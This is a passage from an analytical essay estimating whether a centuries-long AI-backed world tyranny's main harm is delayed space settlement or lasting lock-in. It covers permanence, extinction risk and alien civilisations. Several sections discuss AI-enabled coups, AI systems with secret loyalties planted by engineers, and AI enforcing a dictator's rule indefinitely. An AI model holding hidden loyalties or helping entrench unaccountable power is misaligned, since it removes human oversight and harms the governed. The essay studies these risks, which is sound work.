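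Some people will doubt that such long lives are worth so much, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom rejects another reason for doubt, the idea that a life is complete at about 70 years and gains little from more. If that were true, losing centuries of life extension would matter very little, and the regime's cruelty would again be the main harm. He argues that people expect little from extra years mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

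The interests of the living don't always favour speed. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and at 58 worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. On a person-affecting view, that risk counts in the same way as the hope of a cure. Which of the two is greater depends on how dangerous the technology is, and the value lost by delaying cosmic expansion doesn't affect the comparison.

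### How small a lasting change would match the stall

On the view that counts everyone, a 300-year delay loses 300 years' worth of starlight at full scale, however long the stars shine. A permanent fall in quality makes every year worse, so the loss grows with both the size and the length of the future. For this reason, Ord finds that simply bringing progress forward has trouble competing with reducing existential risk, which also affects the whole future.

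P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future without one. The reference stall multiplies K by (1 − d), where d is at most about 1 in 10 million. If the regime permanently lowers the quality of the later future by a fraction g, it multiplies K by (1 − g), so the two losses are equal when g = d. Lowering P by the same fraction reduces expected value equally. For example, if P is 80%, lowering it to 79.999992% reduces expected value as much as the whole stall does when d is 1 in 10 million.

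Forethought's strong world government, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the later future 5% less valuable, shows how small that is. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of any such choice into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

where 0 marks the world without the government and 1 the world with it. With the unharmed future worth 100, the first part is a gain of 1 and the second a loss of 5, while the reference stall costs only 0.00001. The permanent 5% is therefore as bad as 500,000 such stalls, and the 1% extinction risk is as bad as 100,000.

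Even a small chance of permanent damage can outweigh the delay. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a regime makes the future permanently 1% worse is an expected loss of 1 part in 100,000, a hundred times the loss from a stall.

What a fallen regime did might not matter millions of years later. Ord warns that many changes that look permanent would have happened anyway, and later generations may undo others. If the future is worth 10 billion years at full scale, 1 part in 10 million of it is worth 1,000 such years. To match that, a 1% fall in quality would have to last 100,000 years at full scale. It would first have to survive the much longer period in which settlers spread out, which a bad law or schoolbook wouldn't do.

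Forethought thinks that some arrangements could become permanent. Error-checked copies of AI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely. If star systems are easy to defend, the first division of space among rival groups might also never change. Both claims are speculative, but dismissing them here would take great confidence, because even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a permanent 1% loss is as large an expected loss as the delay.

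Lasting effects could also be good, if survivors of a tyranny take more care over their institutions. For the delay to be the main long-term effect, the good and bad effects would have to cancel to within about 1 part in 10 million, and there is no reason to expect that. It is much more likely that the regime's lasting influence, good or bad, outweighs the 300-year delay.

### Chosen pauses and imposed ones

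A 300-year pause that people chose would lose as much starlight and as many galaxies as an imposed one, but it could bring benefits. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on settling space to prevent a premature division of resources. The ban would also leave time for wide moral discussion before anyone makes irreversible decisions. If the extra time improved those decisions by more than 1 part in 10 million, the gain would outweigh the loss from the delay.

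A regime that punishes dissent and concentrates power gets in the way of this discussion. It may still make some things safer, since it might prevent a terrorist attack that a free society would miss. But it sets the length of the delay to suit itself, whereas a planned pause can end when further waiting stops helping. In Bostrom's models of AI safety, progress is fastest in the first weeks or months after the relevant system exists and becomes very slow within several years. The best policy in those models is to decide when to launch based on safety test results, not to set a date in advance. If learning to govern space followed even a roughly similar pattern, most of a 300-year pause would be wasted, even if everyone had chosen it.

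A voluntary pause can also become an imposed one. Bostrom warns that enforcing a worldwide halt to AI development would require a strong control apparatus, which might push the world towards totalitarianism. A ban on leaving the Solar System would need a similar apparatus, because a single successful launch could defeat it.

A pause may also last longer than people intend. Bostrom writes that each new group of decision-makers might find its own reasons to wait, especially if a single body had control and no competitor could force it to end the pause. Extensions are more likely because each would seem almost harmless, since another ten years would lose only about 1 part in 300 million of the future. Yet if a 300-year pause had even a 1 in 10 million chance of never ending, the expected loss from that chance would be as large as the loss from the 300 years.

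## Would an AI-backed regime stop expansion, and would it end after centuries?

A tyranny that ruled all of humanity would have strong reasons to keep everyone in the Solar System, though it might send out ships if it trusted AI systems to rule for it. Whether it would ever fall is harder to judge and matters much more. If the regime were certain to fall, after 1,000 years on average, the future would lose about 2 parts in 10 million through delay. A 1% chance that it never fell would mean an expected loss of about 1 part in 100.

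### Why a ruler might keep everyone at home

The Solar System is small enough to govern. Crawford (2022) points out in *Brightening the Skies* that a message takes at most 20 minutes to get from Earth to Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while in 1787 a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so if the governor of a colony there rebelled, the capital would not hear about it for over four years, and its fleet would need at least another four years to arrive. The response to a rebellion in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 5 million years.

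The economist Robin Hanson thinks this could tempt governments to ban interstellar settlement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a strong world government, not necessarily a tyranny, that manages economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could undo this management, because their populations could explode, their values could drift and their industries could outcompete those at home. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. The authorities could try to control the colonies from a distance, but a single colony that broke away and kept expanding could undo their success in controlling all the others. A breakaway becomes more likely as the colonies grow more numerous and farther apart.

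A ban has the same weakness, since a single launch could defeat it. If somebody sent out self-copying probes in the regime's hundredth year, the delay would be 100 years, even if the regime ruled the Solar System for another 200. The reference stall requires a ban that prevents every such launch for three centuries, and even North Korea has failed to stop everyone from escaping.

Colonies could also become enemies. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argues against settling even the Solar System, partly because colonists could aim asteroids at Earth. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* adds that Earth's deep gravity well makes it an easy target. In a passage that Crawford quotes, Deudney writes that once people settle space, a government of Earth "becomes one of many world governments". He fears that threats from colonies could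 push Earth's government towards tyranny. A tyrant already in power could instead conclude from the book that a regime with no colonies has no outside enemies.

A free colony could weaken the regime without attacking it. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) argues that contact with non-totalitarian countries demoralises a totalitarian ruler's potential successors. A world regime would have got rid of those countries, but a free colony would have the same effect on its potential successors.

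Crawford answers Deudney by proposing that colonies join an interplanetary federation from the start, with local governments handling local matters. The United States grew from 13 states to 50 this way, and none became totalitarian. Federation might work for a free society, but to adopt it a dictator would have to give away much of the power that the ban on expansion protects.

### Why it might expand anyway

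Many totalitarian rulers have wanted to expand. 80,000 Hours notes that twentieth-century communist leaders hoped for a global communist state, and that about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s. A ruler who believes an ideology is true everywhere, or who wants the prestige of a galactic empire, might expand beyond the Solar System.

Resources are a weaker motive for leaving the Solar System than they seem. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owns a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, would control the future, because no economy on Earth could compete with it. Even a country far behind could overtake the leader by building one first. This gives a regime with rivals a reason to hurry into space, but because the swarm would orbit the Sun, the regime could collect about 2 billion times as much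 sunlight as reaches Earth without letting anybody leave the Solar System.

Expanding early could matter more if we have competitors elsewhere. Hanson expects us to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and a civilisation that had stayed at home would then be at a great disadvantage. He doubts that a government would weigh such a distant danger heavily against its immediate concerns.

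AI might make it possible to govern distant colonies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI system, the "nightwatchman". It would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony, watch for dangerous industrial projects, and block any launch that didn't carry another nightwatchman. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules.

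Forethought wants nightwatchmen to enforce only a narrow code against galactic-scale harms, such as destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. It would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee those limits. A tyrant would want nightwatchmen that enforced many more rules. Designing them could also mean postponing the first launches, so even a regime that intended to expand might start late.

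Such control might not last. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the cosmic commons* that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. The colonists who spread fastest would claim the most territory, whatever the government at home wanted. Nightwatchmen could prevent this only if practically none of them failed.

If the regime expanded on time, people would still reach the galaxies but would live there under its rule. If that made each galaxy worth 90% of what it would be worth in a free future, permanent rule would lose 10% of the free future's value, equal to nearly 2 million reference stalls.

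The regime's collapse on Earth might not free the colonies either. If a probe had left at 99% of light speed 300 years before the collapse, news of the collapse would reach it about 30,000 years after its launch. Even then, a nightwatchman built to obey only the dictator could keep enforcing the dictator's rule. A tyranny that lasted 300 years on Earth might keep ruling other galaxies for billions of years, which would be far worse than a ban on leaving.

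The reference stall is therefore a possible but fairly narrow case, one of several ways a world tyranny could turn out. A regime would have less reason to ban settlement if it could trust its AI systems to rule other stars, but it would struggle to last for centuries if it couldn't trust them at all. The stall requires AI that can stop every launch for 300 years but can't keep the regime in power after that. It also requires a ruler who either doesn't trust AI to govern colonies or doesn't care about other galaxies.

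### Could it last forever?

Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived for some inherent reason or by accident. If the reason is inherent, he says, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If it was an accident, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes, and their regimes could last indefinitely.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most extensive discussion 80,000 Hours has seen of how AI could entrench a ruler. The report argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

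The argument starts from the claim that a ruler could keep error-corrected copies of a complete description of the regime's goals, or of an AI system that understands them, and move the copies to new hardware before the old hardware fails.

Later officials can reinterpret even a perfectly preserved constitution. AGI could remove much of their freedom to reinterpret the rules. If the rules didn't cover a new situation, the regime could run the original AI system again and ask it what to do. If a working system seemed to be drifting from its goals, the regime could replace it with an earlier copy. Keeping copies in many places would protect the regime from local disasters.

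Finnveden and colleagues describe what would be feasible and do not predict that anyone will do it. Their argument assumes that people learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and that the regime is strong enough to defeat any rival.

Critics of long-term planning often object that the effects of our actions "wash out" over very long periods. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that several developments could make effects last. The summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, space settlement and the first immortal beings. Forethought isn't very confident that these will happen, but an AI-backed world tyranny could combine most of them.

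Such a regime might also become harder to overthrow with age. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can lead to a longer one.

One objection is that surveillance alone doesn't enforce anything. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a serious problem for any regime that needs human police, but a regime with reliable autonomous weapons would largely avoid it.

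A regime could also damage the technology it depends on. In a mathematical model by Gomes (2026), deep authoritarianism can coexist with fast progress in AI as long as surveillance works well. When surveillance works badly, deeper authoritarianism coincides with a decline in AI technology, output and welfare. These are numerical results, not observations of real regimes, but they suggest that a tyranny with poor surveillance might lose its technical advantage.

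Copying also has a weakness because, as Forethought admits, identical nightwatchmen would share any bug. Using different designs would avoid this, but each added design would raise the chance that at least one has a dangerous flaw. A dictator's AI police would face the same trade-off, and error correction would preserve any mistake that was there from the start.

The regime's own AI could turn on it. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups says that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects could use advanced AI to seize power, even in established democracies. It lists three things that would help them: an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. An engineer who hid a secret loyalty in the regime's systems could use it to depose the ruler. The report's safeguards include auditing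 AI systems for such loyalties and sharing access among several groups. A dictator would welcome the audits, but couldn't share access without giving up some power.

Failures of this kind would make a particular ruler less secure without necessarily freeing anyone. A coup could install another tyrant, and a bug could leave AI systems pursuing goals that no human chose. The stall would end only if someone who wanted to expand gained control.

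### What the estimates measure

Published estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarianism refer to different events.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges in the next 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 years | 5% |
| Clare, for 80,000 Hours | A leader or group uses new technology to entrench totalitarian rule, over roughly the next century | 0.3% |
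| David Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the universe and causes astronomical suffering indefinitely | perhaps over 1% |

Caplan repeats his 5% estimate on Econlib (2008), calls it a guess, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. 80,000 Hours quotes his conditional estimates, which are 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next 1,000 years and 25% if it falls to one. He therefore worries that people will create a world government to prevent some other catastrophe and end up with a tyranny.

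Clare's figure comes from multiplying three guesses. He gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003.

An earlier version of the same profile used 10%, 3% and 1%, which gave about 1 in 30,000. Clare later raised the estimate about a hundredfold, so we can infer little from either version except that he thinks the outcome is unlikely.

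If Caplan's 5% is spread evenly over ten centuries, it is about 0.5% per century, close to Clare's 0.3%. But their definitions differ. Caplan counts only a world government that lasts 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours defines stable totalitarianism as lasting many millennia or forever, but includes regimes entrenched in just one large country. Neither estimate is the chance that a world regime, once in power, would never end.

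Althaus, who studies the risks from malevolent leaders, was responding to Clare's earlier and lower estimate. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but thinks one could well control a significant part of it. Clare expects other countries to unite against a rising totalitarian power, while Althaus points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Nazi Germany, Italy and Japan did. If autocracies kept only their own share of the world, free countries could still settle space, and expansion might not stall. The harm would then be whatever happened in the autocracies' share.

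### The expected loss

Suppose a regime has taken over the world and banned expansion. Let P be the chance that it never ends, and T the average number of years it lasts if it does. Each year of delay puts about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so

expected loss = P × 1 + (1 − P) × T × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The 1 treats a permanent ban as a total loss, which it very nearly is.

If the regime has a 10% chance of falling each century, it lasts ten centuries on average. The expected loss is then 1,000 years × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, or about 2 parts in 10 million. A 1% chance that it never ends would add an expected loss of 1 part in 100, about 55,000 times as much. The two losses would be equal if the chance of permanence were about 1 in 5.5 million. Counting wasted starlight as well as lost galaxies could roughly double the loss from delay, but this would make little difference to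 the comparison.

A permanent regime might still preserve some of the future's value. If it eventually settled space and the future under its rule were worth a fraction s of a free future, the first term would be P × (1 − s). The table keeps P at 1%.

| Future under a permanent regime | s | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever leaves the Solar System | about 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Settled, and half as good as a free future | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
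| Settled, and 90% as good | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Settled, and as bad as a free future would be good | −1 | 1 in 50 |

Even in the third row, the loss is more than 5,000 times the loss from an average delay of 1,000 years. The two would be equal only if life under the permanent regime were 99.998% as good as life in a free future.

Without any chance of permanence, delay becomes a serious loss only if the regime lasts an extraordinarily long time. To lose 1% of the reachable galaxies, it would need an average life of

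0.01 ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 55 million years,

close to Ord's rounded figure of 50 million and not much less than the time since the dinosaurs died out. Its chance of falling in any century would have to be about 1 in 550,000.

An average that long could also come from a few extreme cases. If 99 of 100 regimes fell within a few centuries and the other lasted 5 billion years, effectively forever for the people living under it, the average would be about 50 million years. The expected loss would be about 0.6%, nearly all of it from that one regime.

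Clare's estimate gives a rough idea of the stakes. If his 0.3% referred entirely to permanent world regimes that banned expansion, the expected loss would be 3 parts in 1,000, over 50,000 times the loss from the reference stall. His figure also covers much milder outcomes, but if only one in a thousand of the outcomes it covers were that bad, the expected loss would still be more than 50 times that of the stall, even if the stall were certain.

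### What 300 years in power would tell us

A regime that has lasted for centuries is more likely to be durable, because fragile regimes tend to fall early. How much more likely depends on how fragile the non-permanent regimes are. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of being permanent at the start. The table shows how that chance rises the longer the regime survives, first if non-permanent regimes have a 10% chance of falling each century, and then if they last 50 years on average, with the same risk of falling every year.

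| Years in power | Chance it is permanent, if others have a 10% risk per century | Chance it is permanent, if others last 50 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 7% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 36% |
| 300 | 1.4% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | over 99.99% |

In the last column, only about 1 in 400 of the fragile regimes survives for 300 years, so most regimes still in power by then are permanent. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century lasted decades at most, which fits this column better than the other. But a regime with advanced AI might last for centuries without being permanent, and its survival would then be much weaker evidence of permanence.

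If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, a regime's risk of falling also declines as it ages. Suppose a regime that has lasted 100 years has a 50% chance of reaching 200, then a 50% chance of reaching 400, and so on with each doubling of its age. A few such regimes would last millions of years, but the expected loss is only about 3 parts in 10 million. Raising the chance of surviving each doubling to 71% increases the loss to about 1 part in 4,000. That is far more than the loss from the reference stall, but only a fortieth of the loss from a 1% chance that the regime bans expansion forever.

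## When could a few centuries cost a meaningful share of the future?

A 300-year stall could cost 1% of the future or more if settling other stars would have ended a serious risk of extinction, if humanity had only about 30,000 years left, or if another civilisation were already spreading through our own galaxy. The earlier estimate of at most 1 part in 10 million assumes that none of this is true. It holds the chance of survival fixed, gives settlers billions of years and treats the reachable galaxies as empty. The assumption about survival is the shakiest. (1% is an arbitrary line for a "meaningful" share, but it is 100,000 times the earlier estimate.)

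### Three more centuries in one place

As long as everyone lives in one place, a single disaster can kill everyone. Ord compares a civilisation spread over many stars to a species, which usually outlives its members. Suppose that extinction has a constant chance r per century, and that this chance falls to almost nothing once people live around other stars. A stall of three centuries multiplies the expected value of the future by (1 − r)³, the chance of living through it. The share lost is

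1 − (1 − r)³, or about 3r when r is small.

A 300-year stall exposes humanity to 300 extra years of danger, regardless of when safety would have come. For example, if colonies needed 500 years to become self-sufficient, the stall would delay that until year 800. The expected loss reaches 1% of the future when r, the risk of extinction per century, is about 1 in 300.

Natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are much smaller than that. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts them at about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, a figure David Thorstad cites in *High risk, low reward*. At that rate, a three-century delay would reduce the future's expected value by 3 parts in 10,000, which is over 5,000 times the share of galaxies that move out of reach in that time.

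*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to limit how high the natural extinction risk could be. With a constant yearly risk μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 14,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The table converts the paper's bounds on yearly risk into risks over 300 years.

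| Evidence | Yearly natural risk | Risk over 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, near-certain bound | below 1 in 14,000 | below 2.1% |
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, likely bound | below 1 in 87,000 | below 0.34% |
| 2 million years of the genus *Homo*, likely bound | below 1 in 870,000 | below 0.034% |
| Ord's estimate | about 1 in 1 million | 0.03% |

This calculation could be biased because only survivors can do it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this with models in which early humans had to reach a further stage, such as language or science, before anyone could look back. If the yearly risk were very high, most species that reached this stage would have reached it fast, so they would see a short history. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The method fails if the further stage always takes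 the same very long time, but they find that implausible because biology and culture nearly always involve some luck.

Even 3 in 10,000 may be too high for the reference stall, which forbids only settlement beyond the Solar System. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit Earth and Mars in quick succession, so a regime that ruled a self-sufficient Mars would have much of the protection that settling farther away would give. Self-sufficiency is demanding, though, and Christopher Lankhof warns in *Security Among The Stars* that a settlement that depends on others may die even if the disaster never touches it. A ruler who kept everyone on Earth could build shelters instead. A commenter on Lankhof's essay guesses that these would be far cheaper and provide most of the same benefit. Extinction is also hard to bring about because, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have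 to kill virtually everyone across all the environments that people inhabit.

### Would other stars be any safer?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bounds don't cover engineered pandemics, nuclear war or AI, because our ancestors never faced them. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, nearly all of it from human activity. If each century of a three-century stall carried that risk and settlement would have ended it, the loss would be 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. The loss would reach 1% even if settlement would have ended only about a fiftieth of the risk.

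Thorstad doubts that settlement would help much with the dangers that dominate such estimates. If a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth, a few colonists on Mars probably couldn't stop it. A group able to engineer a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth could probably spread it to other planets too. Thorstad accepts that settlement might help with climate change, but Ord puts that risk at only 1 in 1,000 for the century, which would make the loss from a stall about 0.3%. People in settlements many light years apart might eventually have time to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but Thorstad thinks this protection is many millennia away.

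That last point matters less for the stall than for Thorstad's argument, which is about whether settlement could make humanity safe soon. A stall delays safety by 300 years whether it would have come in 200 years or 2,000, so it removes the same fraction of the expected future in both cases. But a long wait makes humanity less likely to reach safety at all. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

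Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that not every settlement has to be safe. Hostile AI or a dangerous ideology could travel between planets as information, but only if someone receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact, perhaps using their own AI to enforce the isolation. With enough settlements, a large future would require only a small minority to survive. Rendall also quotes Ord, who is more pessimistic and says that unaligned AI would probably affect all planets if it affected one.

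Commenters on the reply raise two good objections. An AI that wanted to kill everybody wouldn't need a receiver, because an automated probe is much easier to send than a colony. Distance also gives little protection within the Solar System, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about 10 years. Another commenter thinks that more colonies could mean more danger, because any of them might build something that destroys the rest. Rendall answers that defenders would probably have the advantage at interstellar distances, because an attacker would have to project force so far.

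Rendall's argument seems strongest for colonies around other stars that refuse all contact, which are exactly the colonies a tyranny would forbid. Even if we don't find the argument very convincing, the expected loss from the stall can be meaningful. A 1 in 40 chance that settlement would have ended a risk of 1 in 6 per century is enough to make that loss about 1% of the future.

A risk of 1 in 6 is probably too high for the centuries of the stall, though. Much of it comes from AI that its makers fail to control, and an AI-backed ruler has presumably already avoided that failure. A stall adds exposure only to dangers that recur, such as war and engineered disease, and not to those that arise once, when people first build a particular technology.

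### A regime that prevents other disasters

The tyranny could also make human-made catastrophes less likely. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world had much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. If anyone could use cheap materials to make a weapon that killed millions, a state would have to catch almost every attempt. The surveillance that a dictator uses to stay in power might also detect these attempts.

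If the risk would otherwise be 1 in 6 per century, cutting it by a tenth would raise the chance of surviving three centuries from 58% to 61%. To offset the extra natural risk, the regime would have to reduce human-made risk by only 1 part in 1,700. But raising the risk by a tenth would lower the chance to 54%. A regime might do that by putting every weapon under one command or running the same faulty AI system everywhere.

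Preventing disasters also helps less if the regime is temporary. Its police might stop an attack in year 50, but the means to carry out another may still exist when the regime falls in year 300. If its successors are no better at governing dangerous technology, they will face the same risk. Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the period of high risk by putting civilisation under a single authority, because that depends on too many unsettled questions about AI. Nobody knows whether such a regime would be safer on balance, and this uncertainty is far larger than the loss of galaxies and starlight from delay.

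### If humanity has little time left

So far the danger has ended once people settle the stars. Thorstad takes a simple model from Ord in which it never ends. Every century is worth the same amount v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, while at 0.1% it is worth 999. The chance of surviving a three-century stall is about 51% at the higher risk and 99.7% at the lower one. Survivors would have the same prospects as people had before the stall, so if nothing of value happens during it, the expected loss is 49% of the future's value at the higher risk and 0.3% at the lower one.

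These percentages don't change if later centuries are worth more. Thorstad considers cases where a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, its square or its cube. Cubic growth could come from settlers spreading in all directions at a steady speed. The stall delays every stage of this growth by three centuries, so it multiplies people's chance of reaching each stage by the same factor, (1 − r)³.

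At that level of risk, a 49% loss amounts to about two centuries at constant value. The percentage is high because the total value of the future is small. Almost nobody would ever reach another galaxy, with or without a tyranny.

The loss can be much smaller if something other than settlement ends the danger. Many people who think current risk is high also accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that. If only settlement ends the danger, a three-century stall adds three centuries at 20%, and the loss is 49% of the future. If the danger ends after two centuries whether or not anybody leaves the Solar System, the loss is about 0.3%.

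Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed one way the period of high existential risk could end without space settlement. In his model, which Thorstad discusses, people care less about extra consumption as they grow richer and spend more on safety, until existential risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology drives the main risks more than consumption does, and that real societies spend too little on global safety. If Aschenbrenner is right, a tyranny that kept its subjects poor could prolong the danger even if it let them settle space. Poverty would be the cause, so a rich regime would avoid this problem even if it banned settlement.

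We can also suppose that humanity has a fixed amount of time left and that each year is worth the same.

| Time left | Share taken up by 300 years |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 3% |
| 30,000 years | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.03% |
| 1 billion years | 0.00003% |

As in a collapsing universe, the loss can be up to about four times as large if settlers keep spreading until the end.

Uncertainty about how long humanity has left makes the delay matter much less. Suppose humanity will last either 10,000 years or a billion. If the chance of a billion years is even 1%, the expected future is about 10 million years long, and a 300-year delay is 0.003% of it. For the delay to take up 1% of the expected future, the chance of a billion years would have to be no more than about 1 in 50,000. Few of the many people who believe humanity may die out soon have grounds to be 99.998% sure of it.

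Uncertainty doesn't weaken the safety argument in the same way. A 10% chance that settlement would have ended a given risk still counts for a tenth of the full loss, because settlement would have saved people with a long future ahead of them.

### If somebody else is on the way

Other civilisations could set a deadline too. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask why humans seem to have appeared very early. They assume that intelligent life requires n "hard steps", each so unlikely that it usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all n steps within time T then grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, so most civilisations should appear far in the future, on planets around stars that last much longer than the Sun.

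Their explanation is that "grabby" civilisations will have filled the universe by then. A grabby civilisation spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents newcomers like us from arising there. It keeps its territory unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. Any civilisation that evolves independently must therefore do so before a grabby one arrives, which makes early dates like ours normal.

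Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's first adjustable number, the number of hard steps, from the history of life on Earth. They estimate the second, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, by treating our own date as typical, and infer the third, the speed at which these civilisations expand, from the fact that we see none. Slow civilisations would be visible from many places they had not yet reached, while fast ones would arrive soon after their light, so seeing none suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

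Olson had developed a similar approach in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). The share of space that nobody has reached is e^(−X), where X is the average number of civilisations that began early enough, and close enough, to have reached a given place. Olson's later estimates use the absence of visible civilisations and the date at which we appeared in much the same way, but replace the simple power law for when civilisations appear with a more complicated model.

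As before, a 300-year delay moves the border with neighbours who spread at the same near-light speed 150 light years towards us. The shift is only half the delay because, in Hanson and colleagues' model, two civilisations meet halfway between the time we set out and the time the others would have reached our home if we had stayed there. With borders at distance B on all sides, the share of our volume lost is

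3 × 150 ÷ B = 450 ÷ B.

This gives the earlier figure of about 1 part in 2 million for borders a billion light years away. A 1% loss would require borders within 45,000 light years, inside our own galaxy. If we use the time until the meeting instead of the distance, the speed cancels and the share lost is 450 divided by the number of years until the meeting, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Years until the meeting | Share of our volume lost |
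|---|---|
| 45,000 | 1% |
| 6 million | 0.0075% |
| 19 million | 0.0024% |
| 200 million | 0.0002% |
| 2 billion | 0.00002% |

Hanson and colleagues give detailed results for two scenarios. The chance of a meeting reaches 1% within 19 million years in the slower scenario and within 6 million years in the faster one. If the chance stays proportional to the time, the probability of a meeting within 45,000 years is about 1 in 40,000 in the slower scenario and 1 in 13,000 in the faster one. A loss of 1% would also require neighbours that near in every direction.

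On the total view, even these figures may overstate the harm, because galaxies on the far side of the border have inhabitants, while those that cosmic expansion carries out of reach may stay empty. If the inhabitants' lives are as good as our settlers' lives would have been, the total value is the same.

### Doubts about the neighbours

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge the hard-steps model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. Humans may have appeared late in Earth's habitable period because the planet's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends it as consistent with current knowledge and as the simplest explanation for why we see no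 aliens. If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligent life may be more common than Hanson and colleagues assume, but the dates they give for meeting it lose much of their basis.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that searches for galaxy-scale energy use would miss machines that spread quietly. Ord describes how a civilisation could hide by settling a galaxy but delaying visible activity until light from that activity could no longer get ahead of the expanding frontier. In that case, we could learn little from the empty sky about how fast others travel or how close they are.

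Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, avoids hard steps by assuming that each galaxy has a constant chance of producing an expanding civilisation. If expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had produced a civilisation spreading at 10% of light speed. At nearly light speed, one in a billion would be enough. With Kipping's density of galaxies, the starting points would be about 1.5 billion light years apart in the first case and about 15 billion in the second.

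Rivals inside the Milky Way would be a remarkable coincidence at either density. If every galaxy typically produced one near-light-speed expander, X would be about 700 million, and the share of space still untouched would be e^(−700,000,000). Kipping warns against reading too much into our own survival, because an infinite universe would still have some untouched places, and observers like us could live only there. One argument in the paper is that we are more likely to live in a universe where civilisations arise often, which suggests that the rest of the universe will fill up soon. But Kipping considers this argument rough, and the model leaves out the ageing of stars and the time life takes to evolve.

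### How the conditions compare

For each condition, the table gives the break-even point and the loss at either an existing estimate or the long horizon assumed earlier.

| Condition | Needed for a 1% loss | Loss at another value |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement would have ended a natural risk | 1 in 300 per century | 0.03% at 1 in 10,000 per century |
| Settlement would have ended a human-made risk | 1 in 300 per century | 42% at 1 in 6 per century |
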